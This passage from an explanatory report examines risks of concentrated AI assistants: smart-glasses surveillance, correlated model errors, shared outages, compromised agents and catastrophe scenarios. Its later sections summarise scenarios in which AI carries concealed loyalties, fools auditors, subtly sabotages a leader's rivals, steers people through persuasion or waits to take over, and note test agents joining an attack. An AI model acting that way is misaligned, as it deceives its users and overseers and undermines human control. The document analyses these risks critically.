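Other experiments are also small and mostly concern perception. Wang and colleagues cite one with 20 people in which researchers secretly replaced the live view of the room with a computer reconstruction, and no participant noticed without being prompted. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* (2024) describes another in which people mistook false objects for real ones and reacted much more slowly. Afterwards they also hesitated over harmless content, so users may lose trust in a device that has been manipulated.

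Nobody appears to have tested Rosenberg's complete loop on people wearing such a device. Nor does anyone seem to have measured whether advice from glasses changes political opinions more than the same advice on a phone, or whether tracking someone's gaze makes an assistant more persuasive. *CAESAR* (2026) introduces a simulated search-and-rescue task for studying attacks on several headset users at once, and notes that researchers have barely explored the effects on group decisions.

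### Cameras on many faces

Another worry is that millions of cameras on people's faces could give one company a live record of places and of everyone in them, including people who never bought the product. This would take surprisingly few wearers. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone comes into view of 200 strangers a day and that a fraction *p* of those strangers wear cameras that are always on. The chance that at least one camera sees them is

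1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.

Someone who passes 200 strangers in a day has about an 18% chance of passing at least one who wears such a camera if one stranger in a thousand wears one, and about an 87% chance if one in a hundred does. A company could therefore record most people in a city on most days while selling glasses to only 1% of them. Meta has sold enough glasses for less than 0.2% of the world's population, though wearers probably cluster in rich cities.

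The calculation assumes continuous recording, but current glasses mostly record when the wearer tells them to, and they don't send everything to Meta. So the company doesn't have a live record today, but it has some of the means to build one. The Hamburg investigators found empty database tables in the app with names like "face_group" and saw no sign of active face recognition. But PPC Land also reports that in June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the magazine *WIRED* found face recognition software that users could trigger manually to identify people the glasses had seen before. Meta changed the software later that month.

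Bystanders can do little about this. A light on the frame is supposed to warn them, but the investigators found it practically invisible outdoors. On second-generation glasses, it doesn't come on when the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings. Meta may also use the interactions of wearers in Europe to train its models unless they opt out.

### Who controls the map?

Satellite positioning isn't accurate enough to fix a virtual sign to a particular door. A device can instead calculate its exact position by comparing its camera's view with a stored three-dimensional map, then draw the sign in the right place. If most devices used one company's map, that company could decide which signs appear on the street, what they cost and who sees them. For example, it could let a restaurant's rival advertise above the restaurant's entrance.

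Nils Pihl makes this argument in AR Insider. He says devices get their position only by sharing what they are looking at, so surveillance grows with the map. He would prefer each shop, library or workplace to have its own map. Pihl is the chief executive of Auki Labs, which is developing a decentralised alternative, so he has a commercial interest in people fearing a central map. Auki's *Foreword* claims that the winner of this race could "monitor and modify our very thoughts", but offers no experiment to support this.

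The weaker claim, that a map's owner could sell or refuse places on it, is plausible. But the device's maker has more direct control, because it can alter what users see no matter which map they use. Wang and colleagues didn't need a shared map, since the Vision Pro scans the room itself and they used its standard programming tools. Several companies could also maintain rival maps of the same street. Nearly everyone who wears AI glasses now has a pair without a display, so owning a map of virtual signs would give a company little power over them.

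### Will enough people wear them?

Earlier smart glasses did badly. Google Glass never reached a mass market, and Meta has discontinued the Ray-Ban Stories it launched in 2021. The current glasses have done much better, but fast early sales don't guarantee lasting use. Meta's Quest 2 headset sold an estimated 20 million units in two and a half years, more than twice as many as the Ray-Ban Meta line in a similar period. But the headset market has shrunk every year since 2021.

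Growth may already be slowing. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, including its hearing glasses, rose 20% in the third quarter of 2026, to €486 million (Boursorama's *EssilorLuxottica tiré par l'Asie et les lunettes connectées au 3e trimestre* (2026)). Sales of the Meta glasses have slowed after a strong start to the year, according to trend.at's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026).

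Public hostility could limit sales further. *Smart Glasses*, a leaflet from Poland's privacy regulator, UODO, cites a French survey in which 67% of respondents called smart glasses a threat to privacy. Norway's government plans a temporary ban in places such as parks, beaches and schools, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). These rules are mainly about recording, but an assistant in earbuds could steer the wearer without a camera.

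A phone can already do much of what these devices do. It has a camera, microphones and location data, and it can send unprompted suggestions or speak them privately through earbuds. Glasses mainly add a constant view of what the wearer is facing, and they are easier to use unnoticed. These differences matter a lot for bystanders and for the feedback loop, but a company that wanted to influence a whole population could reach far more people through phones, which billions of people own.

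Steering through glasses would probably be harder to investigate than steering through a chatbot, because researchers can't easily send a hundred people with different histories through the same shop. In Hamburg, investigators couldn't read most of the traffic between the app and Meta because it was encrypted. But the app kept a log on the phone with the text of the assistant's spoken replies, so researchers could collect these logs from volunteers and compare them.

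## Do people who rely on the same few assistants fail together?

People who use the same assistant tend to get the same wrong answers, and people who use different assistants often do too. Correlated failure means errors or breakdowns, intended or not, that affect many users or systems together because they share a component, such as a model, a search index or a data centre.

The damage from mistakes depends on their timing as well as their number. Suppose 5% of the answers people get about medicines are wrong. If the errors are spread over many drugs and many weeks, pharmacists can catch a lot of them. If everyone gets the same wrong answer about one common drug in the same week, hospitals could fill up even if the error rate for the year is still 5%.

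### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose each assistant answers a question wrongly with probability *p*, and a wrong answer misleads everyone who uses that assistant. The correlation between two assistants' errors is *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. *H* is the Herfindahl index with market shares written as fractions, so a monopoly scores 1 instead of 10,000. Over many questions, the share of users misled then has

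mean = *p*

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*].

The bracket is the sum of two parts. Each assistant contributes the square of its share, and those squares add up to *H*. Each pair of different assistants contributes *ρ* times the product of their shares, and the products of shares add up to 1 − *H*. The total is *H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*), or *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*.

Take *p* = 0.05. For five equal assistants, *H* is 0.2, so if *ρ* is 0.6 the variance is

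0.05 × 0.95 × [0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2] = 0.0323.

The square root of this is the standard deviation, about 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

| Market | *ρ* | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant | – | 22 |
| Five equal assistants | 0 | 10 |
| Five equal assistants | 0.6 | 18 |
| A hundred equal assistants | 0 | 2 |
| A hundred equal assistants | 0.6 | 17 |

The average share of people misled is 5% in every row. When everyone uses one assistant, its answer to a question misleads either everyone or no one, but with a hundred assistants whose errors are unrelated, a few percent of people are misled on nearly every question. If errors correlate at 0.6, going from five assistants to a hundred barely reduces the chance that many people are misled at once.

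A second opinion is also less useful when assistants tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two assistants each have an error rate of *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. If one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 5%, that chance is 5% if the errors are uncorrelated and 62% if the correlation is 0.6.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same expression to AI agents that manage people's investments. Kohli assumes that models' views have a correlation of 0.48 and that 40% of the variation comes from each client's own circumstances. He uses an *H* of 0.66, based on usage data that give one provider 80.5% of the market. With these values, the agents behave like about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Sensor Tower's market shares imply an *H* of about 0.31, which would raise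 the number to 2.6. Spreading the clients perfectly across providers would raise it only to 3.5.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The formula is only useful with a realistic value for *ρ*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took a first step toward estimating one, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% on the second, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

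Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably show part of this agreement too. The 60% also differs from *ρ* because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong together.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *ρ* itself by asking models to pick the better of two responses and comparing their choices with trusted labels. On a set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. By their measure, the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

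That trio may be unusually similar. When the researchers added three Gemini models, the average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42. The Gemini models correlated with each other at 0.40, so a second opinion from another company's model was no more independent than one from another Gemini model. With *p* at 0.05 and today's market shares, a *ρ* of 0.42 gives a standard deviation of about 17 points, compared with 12 if errors were unrelated. But these correlations come from judging pairs of responses, which is a narrow task, and they could be quite different for everyday questions.

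The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. The small models were right about two-thirds of the time, which makes them poor advisers, but they can still be a useful check because they tend to make different mistakes.

Researchers have found shared errors in other tasks too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that different models' errors correlated at roughly 0.37 to 0.60. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on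 98.4%.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

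Spiro also checked whether people had picked up the models' errors, as the formula assumes. He looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no detectable influence, though the study could easily have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Most people who ask an assistant about a rash or a tax form don't have that advantage in accuracy.

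### Why they err alike

The companies train their models on much of the same internet text and then reward similar kinds of answers. Better models may also converge because they pick up the same patterns in that text. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to a wrong price. The remaining parts were more correlated between more capable models, and having the same maker made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so this result is suggestive at best, though it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found in a much larger sample.

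Models can also fail together because they all read the same thing. Ross and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, their agreement helped prices follow the asset's true value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the information about the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

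Personal assistants read many of the same websites, so a false report on a widely cited page could have a similar effect. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

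The October study partly repeated an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025. Significant problems appeared in 51% of answers in the earlier test and 37% in the BBC's part of the October study. The companies have since replaced all the models, so the current rates may well be lower.

These percentages measure *p* but provide very little information about *ρ*, because four assistants can each be wrong a fifth of the time on entirely different stories. They could plausibly share errors caused by outdated information, though. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death, and any assistant that answers from old training data instead of searching the web can make that mistake.

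### Do they have the same ideas?

Similar answers can cause trouble even on the many questions that have no wrong answer. For example, if every assistant in a city recommends the same good evacuation route, too many people take it and it becomes congested.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were using software that converts a text's meaning into numbers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly answered that time is a river.

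The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. The pairs Jiang and colleagues were testing passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity they found seems to be real. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river.

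Neither team asked people to write metaphors about time, and people might also have said "river". Research by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues cite, did include people and found that models' creative answers resembled each other much more than people's did. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the prompt reliably produces more varied answers. This helps users who want variety, but people fleeing a burning city won't ask for an unusual route.

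### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call widespread reliance on a single decision method "algorithmic monoculture," after the practice of planting one crop everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan made the best-known formal argument against it in 2021. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) explain the 2021 model, then dispute much of what people have concluded from it.

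Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared method of ranking job candidates can be just enough more accurate than two firms' own methods that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. In their model, each firm hires one person, in random order. Neither can see the true ranking of the candidates, and the errors of the firms' own methods are independent. When both use the shared method, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on a list that may already be wrong, instead of getting a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

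Something similar could happen with assistants. Suppose there are five independent assistants, each wrong 5% of the time, and a new one arrives that is wrong 4% of the time. Each user has a good reason to switch, and no reason to consider how switching affects the risk that everyone is misled together. If they all switch, the average share of users misled falls from 5% to 4%, but the chance that everyone is misled on the same question rises from about one in three million (0.05⁵) to one in 25.

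Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture is less harmful than its critics claim. People make correlated errors too, such as overrating attractive job applicants, so replacing a shared algorithm with human judges wouldn't make errors independent. If firms are free to choose their methods, the outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one. A single system could also combine many methods, and in their simulations this did slightly better than using the methods separately. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in ninety.

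They also reject the common worry that a shared algorithm will lock some people out of every job, because if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 firms used a variety of language models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). But when each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job, applicants who found work got firms they liked better if every firm used the same model. Employers did best with the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike.

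Some of these defences work less well for assistants. A fixed number of jobs limits how many people an algorithm can exclude, but any number of people can believe the same wrong thing about a drug. The simulations of a combined system also assumed that the methods' errors were independent. On Colombian law, 15 real models did worse together than the best one did alone.

The stronger objection is that people already relied on shared sources before chatbots. Most used the same search engine, and doctors who learned from the same textbook presumably made some of the same mistakes. Nobody has measured *ρ* for those sources in a way that allows comparison with the 0.42 for leading models.

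### When the service goes down

On 18 November 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Rival companies make the two assistants, but both depended on Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic. The social network X went down too. According to Cloudflare, a file that its bot-detection system uses grew past a size limit and crashed the software that handles traffic. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

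Four weeks earlier, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in Virginia had disrupted Perplexity and Amazon's Alexa, along with Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks. OpenAI has also caused outages itself. In June 2025 a routine update to its servers left many people unable to use ChatGPT properly for much of a day.

Simultaneous outages like the one in November would be extremely rare if assistants failed independently. Suppose each of two assistants is unavailable for nine hours a year, or about 0.1% of the time. By chance alone, both would be down at once for about 30 seconds a year. A single fault at Cloudflare caused roughly three hours of simultaneous outage.

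Market shares don't show this kind of dependence. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study that Microsoft helped fund, that no single company that helps supply an AI system knows how all of it works. Someone who keeps a second assistant as a backup can't easily find out whether it relies on the same data centre or network company as the first.

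A backup assistant also needs enough capacity for the people who switch to it. ChatGPT went down on 4 June 2024, and Claude and Perplexity had problems the same day. The news site TechCrunch suggested that people switching from ChatGPT might have overloaded them. If all of ChatGPT's users moved to Gemini for a morning, Gemini would have to serve more than two and a half times as many people as usual, by Sensor Tower's estimates.

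In 2025, an assistant outage mostly prevented people from asking questions and getting help with writing or code, and they could still do those things another way. An agent outage could also lead to an unpaid bill or a missed booking. People might take longer to notice these failures, because they delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch them.

### When someone breaks in

A stolen password usually exposes only one person's accounts, but a serious flaw in a popular agent could expose the accounts of everyone who uses it, because they have already given it permission to read their mail or spend their money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the general point that a fault in a shared model affects every agent at once, and that having more agents doesn't reduce the risk. Its figures are illustrative rather than estimates. In Kohli's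 model of investment agents, today's concentration makes the damage from one compromised provider about 5.7 times as large as it would be in a diversified market.

Using several suppliers gives less protection if their products have the same weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a model trained on a larger model's outputs can inherit that model's exploitable defects.

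Spending limits and approval rules should contain much of the harm when an agent is misled about a single task. But the same company usually writes both the agent and the software that enforces its rules, so a flaw in that software would weaken every user's protection at once. In July 2026, according to the research group METR, about 700 OpenAI agents in a test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, though none of them were personal assistants.

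### A costly day or a catastrophe?

The outages of 2025 ended within a day. A shared failure could become a catastrophe only if it did serious damage before anyone could stop it, or lasted so long that people couldn't recover. It would also have to disrupt something people can't do without, when the older ways of getting it no longer worked.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives a widespread blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid as an example of sudden harm. One pattern it considers is herding among agents that trade electricity. The blackout is a scenario, not evidence, and personal assistants don't run power grids. They might still affect one if millions of them started charging cars in the minute the price dropped, though grid operators have an obvious reason to plan for this.

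In a more detailed model from finance, Kohli ran simulated agents through past market movements and estimated that agents managing 10% of the market would have made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. Spreading them across more providers barely changed market-wide selling (0.2%). The agents sold together because they followed similar automatic rules for cutting risk and acted on them the same day. Varying those rules, spreading sales over several days and adding a brake on trading reduced the worst selling by 63%. The study is a simulation by one independent researcher, but it shows that the correlation between models' opinions, used in the formula above, doesn't capture everything that can make agents act together.

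A deeper crash would ruin many people, but markets and economies have recovered from crashes before. Slow failures are harder to judge. An error that every assistant repeats could last for years, because people who checked it with another assistant would get the same answer. They might also lose the skill to check it themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a mathematical study of financial markets, describes dependence on AI as a ratchet. In most models of shared error, the danger falls as soon as the errors become less alike, but it doesn't fall if people can no longer do the work without AI. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and people relearn skills when they have to.

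None of these failures comes close to an existential catastrophe by itself. A failure that ends when engineers restart some servers can't permanently destroy humanity's potential, and even a long-lived error leaves people alive who can discover it.

A few well-defended suppliers may well also be safer than many weak ones. A large company can afford a big security team and can fix a flaw for a billion users in an afternoon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one strong supplier serves everyone and has a 0.1% chance each year of a breach that affects all its users. Alternatively, a hundred weaker suppliers each serve 1% of users and have a 5% chance each year of such a breach. On average, breaches would affect 0.1% of users a year in the first case and 5% in the second.

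The worst case, in which everyone is affected at once, happens about once in a thousand years with one supplier and practically never with a hundred independent ones. Someone who mainly wants to reduce ordinary fraud should therefore prefer the one strong supplier, while someone worried about the collapse of a whole society has a reason to prefer the hundred, despite more everyday breaches. That reason holds only if the suppliers are independent. A hundred small agents that all rent the same three models would have both weak defences and shared errors.

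## How could control over assistants lead to a catastrophe?

Control over assistants could lead to an existential catastrophe only if something permanently stopped people from undoing its effects. Researchers have suggested three ways this could happen. A few people could seize power and become impossible to remove, societies could lose the ability to correct their beliefs, or people could slowly lose their influence without anyone planning it.

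Control over assistants might play a different part in each catastrophe. It would be a cause if the catastrophe couldn't happen without it, and an aid if it only made the catastrophe easier to bring about. It would be a symptom if it resulted from the same changes as the catastrophe, in which case removing it would help very little.

### A few people seize power

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey illegal orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and enough other people have to keep going to work. Even dictators depend on this cooperation, and any of these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three developments that could make most of this cooperation unnecessary.

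Leaders could replace people with AI that obeys only them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening it. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots therefore carry out some orders that human soldiers would have refused.

Someone could also give an AI system a concealed loyalty, so that it seemed to serve everyone while secretly favouring one person.

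A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Rising costs could leave fewer companies able to develop the best models, and a company whose AI can do AI research might then pull far ahead of the others. Inside that company, AI could replace most of the researchers, leaving only a few executives with access to the best system. By April 2025, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. These companies also lead the market for assistants.

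All of this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at the work involved in seizing power, which Forethought considered far beyond the systems of 2025. The argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes good enough to replace soldiers, officials or a company's staff, or at least to outwit them.
2. One person or a small group controls that AI.
3. Nobody else stops them in time.
4. Nobody can remove them afterwards.

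Most of Forethought's scenarios would work without control over assistants, so it isn't among the premises. A general with an army of obedient robots could take power without assistants that speak well of him. Assistants matter more in conventional coups, where people still do the fighting.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. According to Forethought, coups often succeed because they seem certain to succeed, which discourages people from opposing them. Suppose 800 of an army's 1,000 officers oppose a coup, but each will resist only if they expect at least half of the other officers to resist too. If they know each other's views, all 800 resist and the coup fails. But if each believes that most of the army has already joined, none of them resist, even though all 800 still oppose the coup.

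A shared assistant could create that belief. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most military staff use the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few senior officers hack into it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This is much easier than changing someone's politics, because the staff only need to believe something false about each other for a few hours. It therefore doesn't matter that most of the effect in persuasion experiments fades within months.

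Officers could phone a colleague at another base and find out that the adviser was wrong. Forethought answers that plotters with much better hacking tools than anyone else could break into the military's communications too. The adviser itself might not have to be much better than today's assistants, provided that officers trusted it, but the hacking would probably need far stronger AI. If the plotters could manage the hacking, control over the adviser would come close to being the cause of the coup, but Forethought offers this as one path among many.

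Elected leaders could also use AI to remove the limits on their power one at a time. Forethought imagines a head of state who wins landslides with perfectly targeted messages, has AI select which opponents to prosecute, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign country so that he can declare an emergency. The landslides would require far stronger persuasion than any experiment has measured. The prosecutions might be easier, because governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers against chosen people.

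### A company head takes over quietly

Assistants play a larger part in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario set mainly in 2027 and 2028. The head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will soon push him aside. In August 2027, before it can, he uses his access to make the company's AI loyal to him. The government then sets up an oversight committee. A few of its members consider taking more power, but the AI talks them out of it. In early 2028 the AI and the committee persuade the government to merge the rival American projects into OpenBrain's, supposedly to stay ahead of China.

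By late 2028, anyone with ambition asks this AI for advice. It helps everyone with their speeches and posts, but it gives better help to the company head and his allies, and it subtly sabotages his rivals at important moments. A candidate who asks it whether to hold a risky press conference is in effect asking her opponent's adviser. The AI also runs the ranking on most social networks, or writes the code for it, and shows flattering stories about the company head to slightly more people. One of his allies wins the presidency and appoints him as a special adviser. Without using the army, he gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him and eventually makes all the real decisions.

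The maker of a popular assistant could try a crude version of this now, for example by having the assistant edit one candidate's speeches a bit less carefully. Doing it at the right moment in thousands of careers, without leaving a detectable pattern, would take a far more capable system. So would other things the AI does in the scenario, such as designing its own successors and fooling the rival companies' auditors.

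Control over assistants plays a supporting role in this scenario. The AI Futures Project thinks the company head is already in an essentially winning position in August 2027, a year before his AI becomes everyone's adviser. The advice and the rankings then make him popular, so he doesn't have to use force.

The scenario depends on four assumptions: the company can give its AI the goals it wants, outsiders can't reliably check those goals, one company has a commanding lead, and its head is willing to seize power. Members of the project gave estimates from 2% to 20% for the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over first, but these are guesses.

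The easiest assumption to doubt is that one company would have a commanding lead. If several companies had similar AI, their systems could check each other's work and warn the government. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. But it argues that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that a few months could become an enormous advantage once AI speeds up AI research. It also sees a serious, though smaller, risk when several companies are equally capable. Shares of the assistant market can't show whether one company has a commanding lead, because they reveal very little about who has the best unreleased model.

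The company head also can't be sure the AI is on his side if nobody can check its goals. An AI that served him would look the same as one that was using him until it could take over. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets for a persuasive AI, partly because they tend to expect AI to turn out well. The AI Futures Project hopes the risk of being used by the AI will deter anyone tempted to seize power with its help. It also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a takeover more easily than it could prevent AI from developing its own goals.

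### Could a dictatorship last forever?

A seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to permanent entrenchment, a state in which nobody can displace a ruler, a group or a set of values any longer. That is much harder to achieve than a long dictatorship. If a regime has the same chance *q* of falling every year, its chance of surviving for *n* years is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. It would have to reduce the annual risk to about 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting that long. Real risks change over time, and a ruler who survives the first few decades may become safer. But to have a good chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime has to eliminate almost every way of falling, including the unlikely ones.

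Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died, allies defected, people went on strike, or another country intervened. Forethought thinks AI could remove all of these dangers. AI could keep pursuing the ruler's goals long after the ruler died. A ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI, and AI workers could make strikes pointless. If AI progress were fast enough, the leading country might dominate all the others, so no other country could intervene.

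The last of these matters most to whether the result is an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship in one country could be terrible, but people elsewhere could still build a good future. All of the claims are also extrapolations to AI that nobody has built. For example, an AI that ran a state for centuries would have to keep its goals unchanged while designing its successors, and nobody knows how reliably it could do that.

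Assistants could protect a regime by preventing its opponents from finding each other. If one system handled everyone's messages and news, it could report people who complained, or never show them that others had the same complaint. This would help the regime but wouldn't be essential, since a ruler with obedient robots could stay in power despite being hated.

### Beliefs that nobody can correct

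A regime would need little force if its people could never come to think it was wrong. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* includes this worry, but the danger she describes doesn't require a dictator.

Her "assistant bot" is designed for one person and gets its influence from being useful. It is right about everyday matters that its user can check, such as bus times or tax deadlines, and it sounds knowledgeable and wise about everything else. About half of its users come to rely on it for advice and expect it to be more reliable than their friends, even on questions whose answers they can't check. Someone who learned to trust it on bus times might also trust it on whether a war is justified. These users also let it filter their news, and they become locked in to the product.

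Barnes points out that an assistant doesn't have to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as it persuades people to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off.

She estimated a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible early enough to matter, assuming someone spent about $100 million on it. By "early enough" she meant at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. After that, she expects the main problem to be AI systems that seek power for themselves, with persuasion as only one of their methods. She called her estimates "very made-up numbers". She gave only a 15% chance to a stronger kind of persuasion, in which people who know an AI may be lying to them still have an even chance of coming to trust it more than any other source.

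Current assistants already have some of these features, including memory, news summaries and a good deal of customer lock-in. Her definition centers on people trusting their assistant more than their friends on questions they can't check, and nobody seems to have measured how many people do.

The rest of her argument is about competition between ideologies. Religions and political movements that recruit hard and keep their members tend to grow. So far, their growth has been limited because people pass ideas on imperfectly, children often drift away from their parents' beliefs, and true ideas have some advantage. Persuasive AI could weaken all these limits. A parent could choose a tutor that taught a child exactly the right doctrine, and believers could ask an AI preacher to help them keep their faith. People would also have good reason to fear the other side's AI, so they would try to make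 sure their families heard only from their own side's AI.

### One worldview or many

Whoever controls assistants could eventually enforce a single worldview. If a state controlled every assistant and AI tutor in a country, people who suspected that their assistant was lying couldn't easily check, because the state would also control any other assistant they asked. Barnes thinks there is probably a point of no return, because once highly persuasive systems are common, the people who control them can take over any attempt to make AI truthful and use it for their own ends. After a generation or two, few people might remember that anyone had ever disagreed with the enforced worldview.

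Such a country would still be vulnerable to the consequences of its false beliefs. Barnes cites Lysenkoism, the Soviet campaign against genetics, as an example of the mistakes a society makes when those in power decide what people believe. Even if assistants told farmers that a bad harvest was good, people would still go hungry. Neighbouring countries could also see what was happening. To make the worldview permanent, the rulers would probably need control of the whole world and AI good enough to run the economy despite the false beliefs.

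The other possibility is that people split into many sealed-off groups. There might be a hundred communities, each with an assistant its members trust completely. Each assistant would block messages from the other communities as manipulation, and would often be right to do so. A community that stopped blocking them on its own might lose its members to a neighbour with a more persuasive AI, so none would stop. The arrangement could therefore last, and there would be no ruler whom people could overthrow to end it.

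Some of the hundred groups might eventually open up, since they would still trade and some people would fall in love with outsiders. The greater danger may be that they fail to cooperate on an urgent problem, such as a technology that could kill everyone, before they have learned to trust each other again. Barnes also worries that such groups might expand as fast as they could without ever thinking together about what kind of future would be good.

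Competition among many independent suppliers of assistants would make a single worldview harder to impose. It could also make people more likely to split into sealed-off groups, because each supplier could serve one community and tell its members what they wanted to hear.

Control over assistants is one of a few possible causes of people coming to share a single worldview, along with control over tutors and AI companions. It matters less for the sealed-off groups, which could develop without anyone trying to steer them. Barnes explains that if companies train assistants on whether customers liked an answer, the assistants will tend to confirm what people already believe. Having an expert check whether an argument is correct costs much more than asking people whether it convinced them.

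### Is the threat exaggerated?

Barnes herself acknowledges that people have often been wrong to worry about new media, and she thinks fears about social media, for example, were probably overblown. She also argues that being easy to manipulate would have harmed our ancestors, so evolution should have left strangers with no simple trick for changing our important decisions. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for ways to control people's minds and had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, although both parties spent a great deal on trying to persuade them.

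Kokotajlo was also cautious, and labelled his essay on persuasion tools as speculation. It opens with another writer's prediction of a system that can produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. But Kokotajlo didn't think such tools were likely to drive the world insane. He expected them to improve only gradually, while defences improved too.

Barnes replies that persuaders have always had too little time with each person. A friend or a spouse probably influences someone's views far more than an advert does, but no campaign can give every voter a friend. An assistant can talk to each of them for hours. Some newer evidence also supports her. In 2021 she found no method that reliably changed political opinions in short conversations, but experiments since then have found that AI can do this, at least temporarily. No experiment has come close to showing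 that an assistant can make people impossible to persuade of anything else.

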